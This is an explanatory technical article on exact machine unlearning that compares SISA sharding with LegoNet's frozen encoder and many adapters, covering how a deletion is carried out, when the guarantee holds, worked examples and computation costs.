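# Frozen Encoders with Multiple Adapters for Deleting Training Data at Low Cost

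## What it takes to remove data from a trained model

Machine unlearning is the removal of specific training data from a trained machine-learning model. The obvious method is to delete the data and retrain the model from scratch. This works, but for a large model it can take about as much computation as the original training, so most research on the subject is on methods that need less. One family of designs keeps most of the model fixed and trains only small modules on the task's data, any record of which may need to be deleted later.

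Deleting a record from storage does not remove its influence on a model that has already been trained on it. A neural network makes predictions by doing arithmetic with millions of adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. Training feeds the network a small batch of examples, measures the error of its predictions, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce that error, and repeats with the next batch. After thousands of these steps, the weights blend the influence of everything in the training set. No weight corresponds to one person's photograph, so the photograph's influence can't be removed by deleting particular weights.

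*Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2019) explains why an engineer also cannot subtract the photograph's contribution after training. Training is incremental. Step 500 starts from the weights that step 499 produced, so a record used at step 10 affects every later step, including those that use other people's data. Training is also random. The software shuffles the batches and parallel hardware adds more variation, so two runs on identical data end in different weights. Nobody has an efficient way to measure how a single record changed the weights of a deep network. The only reliable way to return to unaffected weights is to restore a copy saved before the record was used, if somebody kept one.

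### Why people ask for removal

Article 17 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), gives people the right to have their personal data erased "without undue delay" on any of six grounds. These include unlawful processing, a successful objection to the processing, and withdrawal of the consent it relied on when no other legal ground remains. There are five exceptions, covering matters such as freedom of expression, scientific research and legal claims. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which coordinates Europe's data protection authorities, counts erasure among the most frequently exercised data rights. For the EDPB's *Implementation of the right to erasure by controllers* (2026), 32 authorities gathered answers from 764 organisations and found that some struggled to delete personal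 data even from ordinary back-ups.

Article 17 does not mention models or weights. Whether an erasure request covers a trained model depends on whether the model still holds personal data, which the EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) leaves to a case-by-case assessment. The board considers that personal data may remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters, and that a model is anonymous only if the likelihood of extracting such data from it is insignificant. Where a developer has used personal data unlawfully, an authority may order it to erase the part of the dataset concerned or, where that is impossible, the whole dataset or the model itself. When deciding what is proportionate, the authority may consider remedies open to the developer, such as retraining. A developer who can retrain cheaply presumably has a stronger case for keeping the model.

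On 21 October 2026, the EU's member states agreed on a negotiating position on changes to the GDPR, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). A new article would let developers train AI on personal data without consent, on the basis of "legitimate interest", according to KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026). Withdrawn consent would then matter less as a ground for erasure, and objections would probably matter more. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reports that the position keeps the existing definition of personal data. None of this is law yet, and the European Parliament expects to settle its own position in February 2027.

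Privacy is one of several reasons to remove data. A company may train on a photo archive under a licence that later ends, or learn that its supplier never had the right to sell the data. *SoK* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 187 works, considers both what a model has learned illicitly and what it has mislearned, which includes wrong labels and records planted by an attacker. The reason for removing data affects how thorough the removal has to be. Bourtoule and colleagues point out that for planted data, it is enough to undo the damage to the model's accuracy. A person who wants their medical scan removed needs a guarantee that it is gone, which good accuracy does not provide.

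### Exact and approximate unlearning

Exact unlearning is that guarantee in its strictest form. Write $D$ for the training data, $D_f$ for the part to forget, $A$ for the training algorithm and $U$ for the deletion procedure, which may use the trained model and the data. Since training is random, $A(D)$ is one draw from a distribution over possible models. The deletion is exact if, for every set $W$ of possible weights,

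$$\Pr[\,U(A(D), D, D_f) \in W\,] = \Pr[\,A(D \setminus D_f) \in W\,].$$

The left side of the equation describes a model that was trained on the unwanted data and then went through deletion, and the right side describes a model that never had that data. The equation holds when each possible outcome is equally likely on both sides. The two models' weights need not be identical, since even two retrainings on the same data produce different weights. Full retraining satisfies the equation because it makes both sides the same procedure.

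Exactness is a property of the deletion procedure, so nobody can confirm it by inspecting the finished weights. Training twice on the same data can produce different weights, and a given set of weights could have come from training with or without the deleted data. The evidence for an exact deletion is therefore the algorithm and some assurance that the code follows it.

Approximate unlearning reduces the influence of the deleted data without reaching that equality. More careful versions put a bound on the gap. Zhang and colleagues give the usual form, $(\varepsilon, \zeta)$-unlearning, in which each of the two probabilities above may exceed $e^{\varepsilon}$ times the other by at most $\zeta$; with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\zeta = 0$, no outcome is more than about 10.5% likelier on one route than on the other, and with both at zero the deletion is exact. Many approximate methods have no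 bound. They continue training on the remaining data in the hope that the old influence fades, or run training in reverse on the unwanted records. In *LegoNet*, Yu, Sun and colleagues (2022) tried the reverse method on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, with one whole class to forget. It was fast, but test accuracy fell to 70.27%, compared with 80.33% after full retraining, and the model still classified 0.5% of the forgotten images correctly, compared with none after retraining. *Teaching Machines to Unlearn*, an explanation for general readers by Choquette-Choo, Chandrasekaran and Papernot, notes that a probabilistic guarantee is hard for non-experts to grasp and may not meet every regulatory need.

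### SISA: retraining only the part that saw the record

Bourtoule and colleagues developed SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated) training, which allows exact deletion without retraining everything. Before any deletion request arrives, SISA limits how far each record's influence can spread.

1. Split the $N$ training records at random into $s$ equal parts, the shards, so that each record sits in exactly one.
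2. Train a separate model on each shard. The models exchange nothing during training, not even gradients (the computed directions in which weights should move).
3. Within each shard, bring in the data in $R$ slices. Train on slice 1 and save the weights as a checkpoint; continue from there on slices 1 and 2 together and save again; go on until the model has trained on the whole shard.
4. To predict, give the input to all $s$ models and aggregate their answers, by majority vote or by averaging their class probabilities. The aggregation rule must not itself learn from the training data, or it too would need retraining after some deletions.
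5. To delete a record, find its shard and slice, remove it, load the last checkpoint from before that slice, and redo the training from that point, replacing the later checkpoints. If the record was in slice 1 there is no clean checkpoint, and the model starts again from random weights.

Deletion in SISA is exact because the other models and the checkpoint were never trained on the record, and later training is redone without it. The simplicity of this argument is a large part of SISA's appeal.

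Choquette-Choo and colleagues give an example with a million records in ten shards. One deletion means retraining one model on 99,999 records, where a single large model would need 999,999, so the saving for one request is about $s$-fold. Slicing adds less than one might expect. A record in the last slice is cheap to remove, but a record in the first slice saves nothing, and the late stages of training, which almost every deletion has to repeat, are the expensive ones because they cover the most data. If slicing leaves the total training time unchanged, the average cost of a deletion is a fraction

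$$\frac{2}{3} + \frac{1}{3R}$$

of the cost of retraining the shard without slices. Five slices bring it to 73%, and no number of slices brings it below two thirds, which is the 1.5-fold limit in the paper. The price is storage for the checkpoints.

In a 2021 paper, Bourtoule and colleagues compared SISA with full retraining on Purchase (shopping records), SVHN (photographs of house numbers), ImageNet (about 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 classes) and a reduced version of ImageNet. They used 20 shards with 50 slices each, but the measured speed-ups were much smaller than 20-fold.

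| Dataset | Training records | Deletions in the batch | Expected share of shards to retrain | Speed-up | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase | 250,000 | 8 | 34% | 4.63× | under 2 points |
| SVHN | 604,833 | 18 | 60% | 2.45× | under 2 points |
| ImageNet | 1,281,167 | 39 | 86% | 1.36× | 19.45 points (top-5) |
| Mini-ImageNet | 128,545 | 4 | 19% | 8.01× | 16.7 points |

Most of the variation in the fifth column comes from the fourth. The experiments handled deletions in batches, and $K$ requests that fall at random on $s$ shards are expected to affect a share $1 - (1 - 1/s)^K$ of them. Each batch was a fixed proportion of its dataset, about 0.003%, so larger datasets had more requests spread over the same 20 shards. ImageNet had 39 requests, enough that nearly every model needs retraining. Its low figure is therefore mostly due to the batch size and has little to do with the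 difficulty of the images.

The accuracy column shows that sharding hurts harder tasks more. With 20 shards, each SVHN model still trains on about 3,000 images per class, while each ImageNet model gets about 64, which is very little for a deep network that starts from random weights. (Top-5 accuracy counts a prediction as right if the true class is among the model's five best guesses.) Even on easy tasks, Bourtoule and colleagues saw accuracy drop by more than 5 points when they used more than 20 shards.

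Their remedy was transfer learning, which means starting from a network that has already learned a related task. They adapted a network trained on ImageNet to CIFAR-100, using SISA with ten shards. The gap to the unsharded model was about 4 points in top-1 accuracy and less than 1 point in top-5. The paper's abstract mentions transfer learning and the 1.36-fold speed-up on ImageNet in the same sentence, but the two results come from separate tests.

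### The fixed part and the trained part

Transfer learning also suggests a different way to reduce retraining. Deleting data from a SISA model means retraining every weight in a complete network, but most of those weights serve a general purpose and can be learned without the deletable data.

A typical classification network has a large encoder and a small head. The encoder, also called the backbone, turns an input into a vector, a fixed-length list of numbers called the input's encoding or features. A good encoder gives similar inputs similar encodings. The head takes only the encoding and outputs the prediction. It is often a single linear layer, which computes a weighted sum of the numbers in the encoding, plus a constant, for each class and predicts the class with the largest result. In ResNet-34, the 34-layer image network that Yu and colleagues used, the encoding has 512 numbers, so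 a linear head for ten classes has 5,120 weights and ten constants. The encoder has about 21 million weights.

Developers first pretrain the encoder on a large external dataset. They commonly then fine-tune the whole network, which means they continue training all its weights on the task's own data. The encoder's weights then depend on records that may later need to be deleted. If developers freeze the encoder instead, its weights are the same whether or not a particular record was ever in the task's data, so deleting the record requires no change to them. This works only if nobody will ask for deletions from the external data, so Yu and colleagues recommend pretraining on public, desensitised or non-personal data.

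Only the adapter, a small module attached to the frozen encoder, remains trainable. The word "adapter" has two uses, and confusing them leads to wrong estimates of the computation required. Yu and colleagues use it for a module on the encoder's output, which is a head in the sense above. Elsewhere, especially in work on language models, it means a small module inside the encoder's layers, which alters the encodings while the original weights stay fixed. Here "adapter" covers both, and "head" refers only to a module on the output. A developer can compute the encodings once, store them, and train a head on them as often as necessary. An adapter inside the layers changes the encoder's computation, so the encoder has to run again on every training pass.

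The computation needed for retraining depends on how many samples training revisits and how many parameters it adjusts. Bourtoule and colleagues checked on SVHN and Purchase that training time grows in proportion to the number of samples. The number of parameters matters because each step computes a gradient and an update for every parameter being trained. A small head also needs far fewer passes over the data than an encoder does. For a single deletion, SISA reduces the number of samples from $N$ to about $N/s$ but doesn't change the number of parameters. With a frozen encoder and one linear head, a deletion revisits all the remaining samples but, in the ResNet-34 example, adjusts some five thousand weights instead of 21 million. LegoNet, the design by Yu and colleagues with one frozen encoder and many adapters, combines the two savings.

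## How a fixed encoder with many adapters trains, predicts and deletes

LegoNet has one frozen encoder and $n$ adapters, each a head that makes a complete prediction on its own. Each training sample affects only $k$ adapters, so deleting a sample means retraining only those $k$. Yu and colleagues set $k$ to 10 and $n$ to 100 or 1,000 in their main experiments.

Developers now often freeze a large pretrained model and train a light head on private data, according to *Exact Federated Continual Unlearning for Ridge Heads on Frozen Foundation Models* (2026). LegoNet adds a rule that sends each record to the adapters that handle similar records, whereas SISA assigns records at random.

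### Training and prediction

Training starts from the pretrained, frozen encoder, which maps an input $x$ to an encoding $\mathrm{En}(x)$. Yu and colleagues pretrained a ResNet-34 on ImageNet, and its encodings have 512 dimensions. For text, they suggest an encoder such as BERT, and the other steps stay the same.

Next, each adapter gets a key, a fixed point in the space of encodings that works as the adapter's address. The developer picks $n$ training samples uniformly at random, $x^*_1, \dots, x^*_n$, and sets

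$$K_j = \mathrm{En}(x^*_j) + \xi_j,$$

where $K_j$ is the key of adapter $j$ and $\xi_j$ is a small random vector. The noise is there so that the model does not store an exact copy of anybody's encoding. Sampling keys from the training data puts many keys where the data are dense and few where they are sparse, so the adapters end up with roughly similar amounts of work. If the developer scattered the keys evenly through the space instead, most of them would have no data nearby and a handful of adapters would handle nearly everything. Once placed, the keys never move.

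The keys determine which samples each adapter learns from. The distance between a sample $x$ and adapter $j$ is

$$\delta(x, j) = \lVert \mathrm{En}(x) - K_j \rVert,$$

the ordinary straight-line distance between the encoding and the key. Every sample activates the $k$ adapters with the smallest distances. Call that set $S(x)$. Adapter $j$'s training list $D_j$ contains each sample $x$, with its label $y$, for which $j$ is in $S(x)$. Since every one of the $N$ samples appears on exactly $k$ lists, the average list has $kN/n$ entries. For CIFAR-10, with 50,000 training images and $k = 10$, that is 5,000 images per adapter when $n = 100$ and 500 when $n = 1{,}000$.

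Each adapter then trains alone on its own list:

$$\theta_j = \arg\min_{\theta} \sum_{(x, y) \in D_j} L\big(M_j(\mathrm{En}(x), \theta),\, y\big).$$

Here $M_j$ is the adapter's small network (a single linear layer in the experiments) with weights $\theta$, and the loss $L$ grows as the prediction gets further from the true label. The formula gives the weights with the smallest total loss over the list. In practice, gradient descent only gets close to that minimum.

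A new input goes through the same steps. The encoder runs once, the $k$ nearest adapters each make a prediction, and the model averages them:

$$p(x) = \frac{1}{k} \sum_{j \in S(x)} M_j(\mathrm{En}(x), \theta_j).$$

The activation rule doesn't use labels, so it works on unlabeled inputs. *SAFE* (Dukler, Bowman and colleagues, 2023), a later design with a frozen encoder and many adapters, calls LegoNet's rule "select-and-average". SISA instead runs every sub-model on every input. If the adapters output raw class scores, averaging $k$ linear layers is equivalent to using one linear layer with the average of their weights. The boundary between two classes can still bend, because inputs in different regions of the space activate different sets of adapters.

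The model averages the predictions of its $k$ activated adapters, but it does not train them together on the loss of that average. Joint training could teach the adapters to correct one another's errors, but it would also make each adapter's updates depend on the others' outputs, and through them on records that were never on its own list.

### Deleting a record

To delete a record $r$, LegoNet does the following.

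1. Encode $r$ and compute its distance to all $n$ keys.
2. Take the $k$ nearest adapters, $S(r)$. Since neither the encoder nor the keys have changed since training, these are the adapters that trained on $r$.
3. Remove $r$ from the list $D_j$ of each of them.
4. Throw away the weights of each of these adapters, start again from random weights, and retrain on what remains of its list.

Without the fresh start in step 4, the deletion would be only approximate. A linear adapter that kept training from its old weights would probably end up with weights close to those from a fresh start, but nobody could show that the result has the right distribution.

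Step 1 recomputes the assignment from the record. A system that stores the lists under record identifiers can look it up instead, which is safer when two keys are almost equally far away, because a rounding difference between two machines could change which key is nearer. The requester's data must also be deleted from storage. *Forgetting by Rewriting* (Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues, 2026), which studies exact deletion on fixed features, points out that any cache of features holds data about individuals, so the requester's entries must be deleted from it too.

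Yu and colleagues tested the procedure on CIFAR-10 with 100 adapters. When they deleted a whole class, accuracy on the deleted images fell from 96.03% to zero, as expected, because no adapter had any examples of that class left. When they deleted 100 random images, the model classified 94% of them correctly both before and after the deletion. This doesn't mean the deletion failed, because a model can recognise a horse in a photograph it has never seen, and accuracy on new test images was about 90% in both cases. However, someone who asks for a deletion can't check it by testing whether the model still classifies their picture correctly.

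### A worked example

As an example, a classifier distinguishes cats from dogs using an encoder that outputs two numbers, so each encoding is a point on a plane. It has twelve training photos and five adapters, A to E, and each photo activates two adapters ($N = 12$, $n = 5$, $k = 2$). Random sampling picked photos 1, 3, 5, 8 and 10 as the sources of the keys, and noise moved each key by 0.1 in both coordinates.

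| Photo | Encoding | Label | Nearest adapter | Second nearest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1) | cat | A | B |
| 2 | (2, 1) | cat | A | C |
| 3 | (1, 4) | dog | B | A |
| 4 | (2, 5) | cat | B | C |
| 5 | (4, 3) | cat | C | B |
| 6 | (5, 4) | cat | C | D |
| 7 | (4, 1) | cat | C | A |
| 8 | (7, 5) | dog | D | C |
| 9 | (8, 4) | cat | D | E |
| 10 | (7, 1) | dog | E | C |
| 11 | (8, 2) | dog | E | D |
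| 12 | (6, 2) | dog | E | C |

To keep the arithmetic short, each adapter in this example is a single number, its estimate of the probability that a photo shows a cat. Cats count as 1 and dogs as 0. Training picks the number that minimises squared error, which is the share of cats on the adapter's list. (A real LegoNet adapter also has weights on the encoding, so its output varies with the input.) The next table shows each adapter's value before and after photo 6 is deleted.

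| Adapter | Key | Photos on its list | Output | List without photo 6 | New output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1.1, 0.9) | 1, 2, 3, 7 | 0.750 | unchanged | 0.750 |
| B | (0.9, 4.1) | 1, 3, 4, 5 | 0.750 | unchanged | 0.750 |
| C | (4.1, 3.1) | 2, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 10, 12 | 0.625 | 2, 4, 5, 7, 8, 10, 12 | 0.571 |
| D | (6.9, 5.1) | 6, 8, 9, 11 | 0.500 | 8, 9, 11 | 0.333 |
| E | (7.1, 0.9) | 9, 10, 11, 12 | 0.250 | unchanged | 0.250 |

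A new photo has encoding (5, 5). Its distances to the keys are 1.90 for D, 2.10 for C, 4.20 for B, 4.61 for E and 5.66 for A, so it activates the two nearest, C and D. The prediction is the average of 0.625 and 0.500, or 0.5625, and the model answers "cat".

Then the owner of photo 6 asks for its removal. The photo's encoding, (5, 4), is nearest to the keys of C and D, so LegoNet removes photo 6 from those two adapters' lists and retrains both from scratch. It leaves A, B and E unchanged. Without photo 6, the prediction for the photo at (5, 5) is the average of 0.571 and 0.333, which is 0.452, so the answer changes to "dog". A new photo at (1, 2) activates A and B, so its prediction is 0.75 both before and after the removal.

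We can check the result by training five new adapters on the eleven remaining photos, with the same encoder and keys. A, B and E get the same lists as before, C and D get the shortened ones, and all five outputs match the last column of the table.

Adapter C has eight photos while every other adapter has four, because its key is in the middle and is the second-nearest key for photos on all sides. The adapters average exactly $kN/n = 4.8$ photos each, but sampling the keys from the data balances the lists only roughly. Any deletion that involves C therefore requires retraining on more photos than you would expect from the average.

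### Why the result equals training without the record

Because the encoder and the keys are fixed, only a sample's own encoding determines whether it is on adapter $j$'s list. Removing $r$ therefore shortens $k$ lists by one entry each and leaves the other $n - k$ unchanged.

Write $T(D_j)$ for the random weights that one training run on $D_j$ produces. If a developer trained the whole model again without $r$, every adapter outside $S(r)$ would get a fresh draw from $T(D_j)$. Its existing weights are already a draw from that distribution, so there is no reason to replace them. Every adapter inside $S(r)$ would get a draw from $T(D_j \setminus \{r\})$, which is what step 4 of the deletion produces. Since the adapters train independently, the probability that their weights fall in any given sets $W_1, \dots, W_n$ is a product:

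$$\prod_{j \notin S(r)} \Pr[T(D_j) \in W_j] \;\times \prod_{j \in S(r)} \Pr[T(D_j \setminus \{r\}) \in W_j].$$

Deletion and complete retraining both lead to this expression, so the two distributions are equal and the deletion is exact.

Deletion is exact for the same reason as in SISA, although a record now affects $k$ sub-models instead of one. *Adaptive Machine Unlearning* (Gupta, Jung and colleagues, 2021) proves that deletion remains exact despite such overlap in a scheme where each sub-model draws its own random part of the data, so that a record may land in several parts or in none. Retraining only the sub-models trained on the record gives exactly the same distribution of models as full retraining, provided that people do not choose what to delete by looking at the published models.

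### What has to stay fixed, and what must not be shared

The proof depends on assumptions that an implementation can easily break. According to Bhattacharjee and colleagues, a guarantee covers a weight only if every input to that weight either can be deleted or does not depend on the data. They therefore use images of random noise, not training images, to compute the constant that sets the overall scale of their fixed features. For a frozen encoder pretrained on other data, they say the guarantee of exact deletion covers only the downstream data, meaning the data used after pretraining.

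A frozen encoder can fail this test by accident. A ResNet's normalisation layers keep running averages of the numbers passing through them, and in common software these averages go on updating in training mode even if every weight is frozen. The encoder would then absorb deletable data, and its encodings would drift between training and deletion. In the example, photo 3 is 3.10 from key A and 3.23 from key C. A small drift could make C the nearer key, and a deletion that recomputed the assignment would then retrain C and leave photo 3's influence in A. The encoder therefore has to run in evaluation mode, with the same image preprocessing every time. Developers also often crop and flip training images at random to vary them. If each altered copy were assigned to its own nearest keys, one photo could affect more than $k$ adapters. Assigning every photo once, from its unaltered version, avoids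 this.

The keys are the weakest part of the exactness claim, because the developer made them from training data and they stay fixed after initialisation. Suppose the owner of photo 8 asks for its removal. LegoNet retrains C and D but leaves D's key at (6.9, 5.1), next to the deleted photo's encoding. A developer who never had photo 8 could not have used it to place that key. The equality above compares two models with the same keys, so it does not account for this difference.

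The chance that a given record was the source of a key is $n/N$. For CIFAR-10 that is 0.2% with 100 adapters and 2% with 1,000. If the record was not a source, the keys are a uniform random sample of the other records, just as they would be in fresh training, and a single deletion chosen without knowledge of the keys is exact. If it was a source, the deletion is incomplete in the strict sense, and a system that handles hundreds of requests will meet such cases. (How much a key gives away about its source is a separate matter.)

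Bhattacharjee and colleagues analyse a repair for a closely related design, whose features depend on centres sampled from the training data. When a deletion removes a centre, the repair draws a replacement at random from the remaining records and recomputes everything that depended on the old one. They prove that this is exact in distribution for deletion requests fixed in advance. In LegoNet, the repair would require moving a key, reassigning samples and retraining every adapter whose list changes. It is not enough if the centres are public, because someone who can see them may delete only other records. All the centres would then stay, whereas full retraining would almost certainly draw different ones. Sampling the keys from external data avoids the problem more simply, but makes the lists less balanced if those data are distributed differently from the training data.

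The same concern applies to any design that uses deletable data to decide how to divide that data. *LMEraser*, by Xu, Wu and colleagues, sorts private data into clusters and trains a separate prompt, a small trainable input to a frozen model, for each cluster. Like LegoNet's keys, the clusters come from data that people may later withdraw. Dukler and colleagues warn that a system structure that depends on the data may itself leak information.

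The last condition is that the adapters share nothing trained on deletable data. In SAFE, the adapters share a layer on top of the encoder, but Dukler and colleagues freeze that layer at random values and train only each adapter's own vectors. A shared loss can also break isolation. The usual classification loss converts scores into probabilities by dividing each by a sum over all classes, so if different adapters supply the scores for different classes, a record in one adapter's data changes the updates of all the others. SAFE instead uses a separate yes-or-no loss for each class, masked so that each adapter learns only from data it is allowed to use.

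*Models Designed to Forget* (2026) takes the idea of keys further but gives up isolation. Its system, MUNKEY, stores each training record's key from a frozen encoder with a small trainable vector that holds what is specific to that record. Deleting a record requires only removing its entry from the memory, without retraining. But the network that reads these vectors also learns from the training data, so the design encourages a record's influence to stay in its own entry but does not guarantee it.

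Settings such as the learning rate are also shared if the developer chose them by comparing accuracy on deletable data. In experiments by Bhattacharjee and colleagues, the best value of one such setting usually beat the second best by a single validation example, so deleting one record could change the choice. Their system checks after each deletion whether the chosen value is still the best, but LegoNet's deletion algorithm does not. A developer who wants the guarantee to cover $n$, $k$ and the learning rate can choose them using external data before training starts.

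## What one deletion costs

The computation needed for a deletion depends on how many training samples the developer has to revisit, how many times, and how much arithmetic each visit takes. For a small head on a frozen encoder, a visit can take more than 300,000 times as much arithmetic if the encoder has to run again.

### A cost formula

A multiply-accumulate is one multiplication followed by one addition. Let $F$ be the number of multiply-accumulates needed to run the encoder once on one input, and let $P$ be the number of weights in a linear head. A linear head uses each weight once per input, so a prediction takes $P$ multiply-accumulates, and computing the gradient takes about $P$ more.

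Suppose retraining lasts $e$ epochs, where an epoch is one round through the training list. Write $v$ for the number of sample visits in an epoch, added up over every adapter that needs retraining, and $p$ for the total number of encoder passes. The deletion then costs about

$$C_{\text{heads}} \approx pF + 2evP.$$

LegoNet also has to compare the record's encoding with $n$ keys, but with 100 keys of 512 numbers that adds only about 51,200 multiply-accumulates.

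In SISA the whole network trains. Every visit needs a forward pass and then a backward pass to compute the gradients, and the backward pass takes roughly twice as much arithmetic as the forward one. The cost is therefore about

$$C_{\text{SISA}} \approx 3evF.$$

$F$ is much larger than the number of weights in the encoder because an image network applies the same weight at many positions in the picture. According to PyTorch's *resnet34* reference page, ResNet-34 needs 3.66 billion operations for an image of 224 by 224 pixels. It has about 21 million weights, so it uses each one about 170 times per image on average. The number of parameters that two designs retrain is therefore a poor basis for comparing their computation, unless encoder passes are counted too.

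### Storing the encodings

If the developer stores the encodings, the encoder runs once per image instead of once per image per epoch. This makes training much faster and cheaper, as fchollet notes in *Transfer learning & fine-tuning* (2020), a guide to the Keras software library. The saving is larger for deletions, because every later retraining reuses the stored encodings, and $p$ falls to zero.

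The storage is modest. For CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images and encodings of 512 numbers, at four bytes per number,

$$50{,}000 \times 512 \times 4 = 102.4 \text{ million bytes},$$

or about 102 MB. The uncompressed images take 154 MB, so the encodings are smaller than the data they came from. Two-byte numbers would halve the figure, and longer encodings raise it: Bhattacharjee and colleagues needed 541 MB for 44,000 encodings of 1,537 numbers, stored at eight bytes each. At 512 numbers and four bytes, all 1.28 million ImageNet photographs would fit in 2.6 GB.

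The drawback, as fchollet points out, is that the developer can no longer randomly alter the images during training, a technique that helps most when data are scarce. The developer could instead store encodings of a few altered copies of each image. Five copies per image would take about 512 MB for CIFAR-10, and deleting an image would require removing all five encodings.

The next table applies the formulas to one deletion from CIFAR-10, with images enlarged to 224 by 224 pixels. Both LegoNet settings use $k = 10$.

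| Design | Weights retrained | Sample visits per epoch | Multiply-accumulates per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|
| One network, all weights trained | 21.3 million | 50,000 | 549 trillion |
| SISA, 10 shards | 21.3 million | 5,000 | 55 trillion |
| LegoNet, 100 adapters, encoder run on every visit | 51,200 | 50,000 | 183 trillion |
| LegoNet, 100 adapters, stored encodings | 51,200 | 50,000 | 512 million |
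| LegoNet, 1,000 adapters, stored encodings | 51,200 | 5,000 | 51 million |
| One linear head, stored encodings | 5,120 | 50,000 | 512 million |

If the encoder runs each time training uses an image, LegoNet with 100 adapters does more than three times as much arithmetic per epoch as SISA, even though it retrains about 400 times fewer weights. It can still finish first because its adapters need fewer epochs. The ten neighbouring adapters also share many images, so one encoder pass could serve several of them. If the encodings are stored instead, training all ten adapters for thirty epochs takes about as much arithmetic as running the encoder on four images.

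The last row gives the baseline for LegoNet, a single linear head on the same frozen encoder. Retraining that head on all the remaining data takes exactly as much arithmetic as LegoNet with 100 adapters. Dividing the data among 100 adapters therefore saves no head computation, and only better accuracy could justify it.

### Correcting LegoNet's parameter counts

A deletion from CIFAR-10 requires retraining ten adapters of 5,120 weights each, or 51,200 weights in all. Yu and colleagues compare this with 3.68 million parameters for a SISA sub-model, a 72-fold difference. The 3.68 million figure is almost certainly a mistake, because a chart in the same paper appears to swap the labels for parameters and operations. The chart lists ResNet-34 with 3.68 billion parameters and 21.34 million operations per prediction, whereas PyTorch lists 21,797,672 parameters and 3.66 billion operations.

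A little arithmetic supports this. PyTorch's count includes a head for ImageNet's 1,000 classes, which has 513,000 parameters. With a head for the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 instead, the total is 21,335,972, which rounds to the chart's 21.34 million. (Counts of operations are less tidy. Hugging Face's *Model card for resnet34.a2_in1k* has 3.7 billion multiply-accumulates, while OpenVINO's *resnet-34-pytorch* has 7.34 billion operations for the same network, presumably because it counts each multiplication and each addition separately.)

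A SISA sub-model for CIFAR-10 actually has 21.3 million parameters, about 416 times what LegoNet retrains. The erroneous figure of 3.68 million makes LegoNet look worse than it is. It also contradicts Yu and colleagues' statement in the same paper that the encoder has thousands of times as many parameters as an adapter. An adapter has 5,120 parameters, so the ratio is about 4,200 with the correct figure and only about 720 with the erroneous one.

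The error makes LegoNet's storage overhead look smaller than it is. On CIFAR-100 an adapter has 51,200 weights, so 1,000 adapters have 51.2 million. In the chart, these are added to a base of 3.68 billion for a total of 3.73 billion, and Yu and colleagues conclude that the number of parameters changes little as $n$ grows. With the true base of 21.3 million, the total is 72.5 million, 3.4 times the encoder alone. At four bytes per weight, the adapters take 205 MB, the encoder 85 MB and the keys 2 MB.

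LegoNet is still only about a third the size of ten SISA sub-models, which take up 853 MB. But the total size of its adapters is not negligible, and it grows with the number of adapters and the number of classes. On CIFAR-10, 1,000 adapters take up only about 20 MB.

### How many samples a deletion revisits

Yu and colleagues argue that LegoNet saves computation on each deletion by retraining fewer parameters and revisiting fewer samples. Retraining fewer parameters does save computation, but the saving from revisiting fewer samples depends on the settings.

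Retraining $k$ adapters with an average of $kN/n$ samples each takes about $k^2N/n$ sample visits per epoch, against $N/s$ for SISA. LegoNet therefore makes fewer visits only if

$$\frac{k^2N}{n} < \frac{N}{s}, \qquad \text{that is, if } n > k^2 s.$$

LegoNet can meet this condition only if $n$ is large compared with $k^2$. Yu and colleagues write that it can because $k$ is much smaller than $n$, but that isn't enough. With $k = 10$ and ten SISA shards, both designs make 5,000 visits when LegoNet has 1,000 adapters. With 100 adapters, LegoNet makes 50,000, ten times as many as SISA, so its advantage there comes entirely from the smaller modules. Reducing $k$ is the quickest way to cut the visits, since halving it cuts them to a quarter, but it also leaves fewer adapters to average.

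The expression $k^2N/n$ is also slightly optimistic, because a random record is more likely to be on a long list than on a short one. If adapter $j$ has $|D_j|$ samples, a random deletion involves it with probability $|D_j|/N$, and the expected number of visits before removing the record is

$$\sum_{j=1}^{n} \frac{|D_j|^2}{N}.$$

This equals $k^2N/n$ only when all the lists have the same length. In the earlier example with twelve photos, four adapters have four photos each and one has eight, so a deletion takes 10.7 visits on average instead of 9.6. If the standard deviation of the list lengths is half their mean, the average number of visits rises by 25%.

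### The measured times

Yu and colleagues measured the average time per deletion over 100 deletions from CIFAR-10. They compared the two designs at equal segmentation, $s = n/k$, so that a SISA sub-model and a LegoNet adapter train on the same number of samples. LegoNet makes ten times as many sample visits in every row because it retrains ten modules, while SISA retrains one.

| Segmentation ($s = n/k$) | Samples per module | SISA | LegoNet, $k = 10$ | Speed-up |
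|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5,000 | 951 s | 311 s | 3.1× |
| 20 | 2,500 | 493 s | 191 s | 2.6× |
| 50 | 1,000 | 234 s | 134 s | 1.7× |
| 100 | 500 | 147 s | 123 s | 1.2× |

LegoNet is faster in every comparison, but only slightly at 100 segments. The paper's most favourable comparison is between LegoNet with 1,000 adapters, which takes 123 seconds, and SISA with ten shards, which takes 951, so LegoNet needs 12.9% of the time. Comparing different numbers of segments is reasonable because SISA loses far too much accuracy at 100 shards to be practical. But most of the roughly eightfold speed-up comes from cutting the data into smaller pieces, which harms LegoNet's accuracy less than SISA's.

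The speed-ups are much smaller than the 416-fold difference in parameters, probably because of fixed overhead. LegoNet's lists shrink tenfold from the first row to the last, but its time falls only by a factor of 2.5. A straight line fitted to LegoNet's four times against list length gives about 95 seconds for an empty list, and the same fit for SISA gives about 55 seconds. On this fit, around three quarters of LegoNet's time at 100 segments would go on work that doesn't depend on how much data the adapters have, such as setting up ten training runs.

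Arithmetic in the heads probably doesn't account for most of the 311 seconds that a deletion took in LegoNet with 100 adapters. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a ten-class logistic-regression head, a linear head that turns scores into probabilities, on 45,000 stored CIFAR-10 encodings of 512 numbers. It took 8.0 seconds on a CPU. The LegoNet deletion involves a similar amount of work, 50,000 visits with heads of the same size, but took nearly 40 times as long. The hardware and training methods differ, so that ratio is only a rough guide. Repeated encoder passes or software overhead seem more likely to explain most of the time, and a developer who stores the encodings and trains the ten heads together should be able to delete examples much faster.

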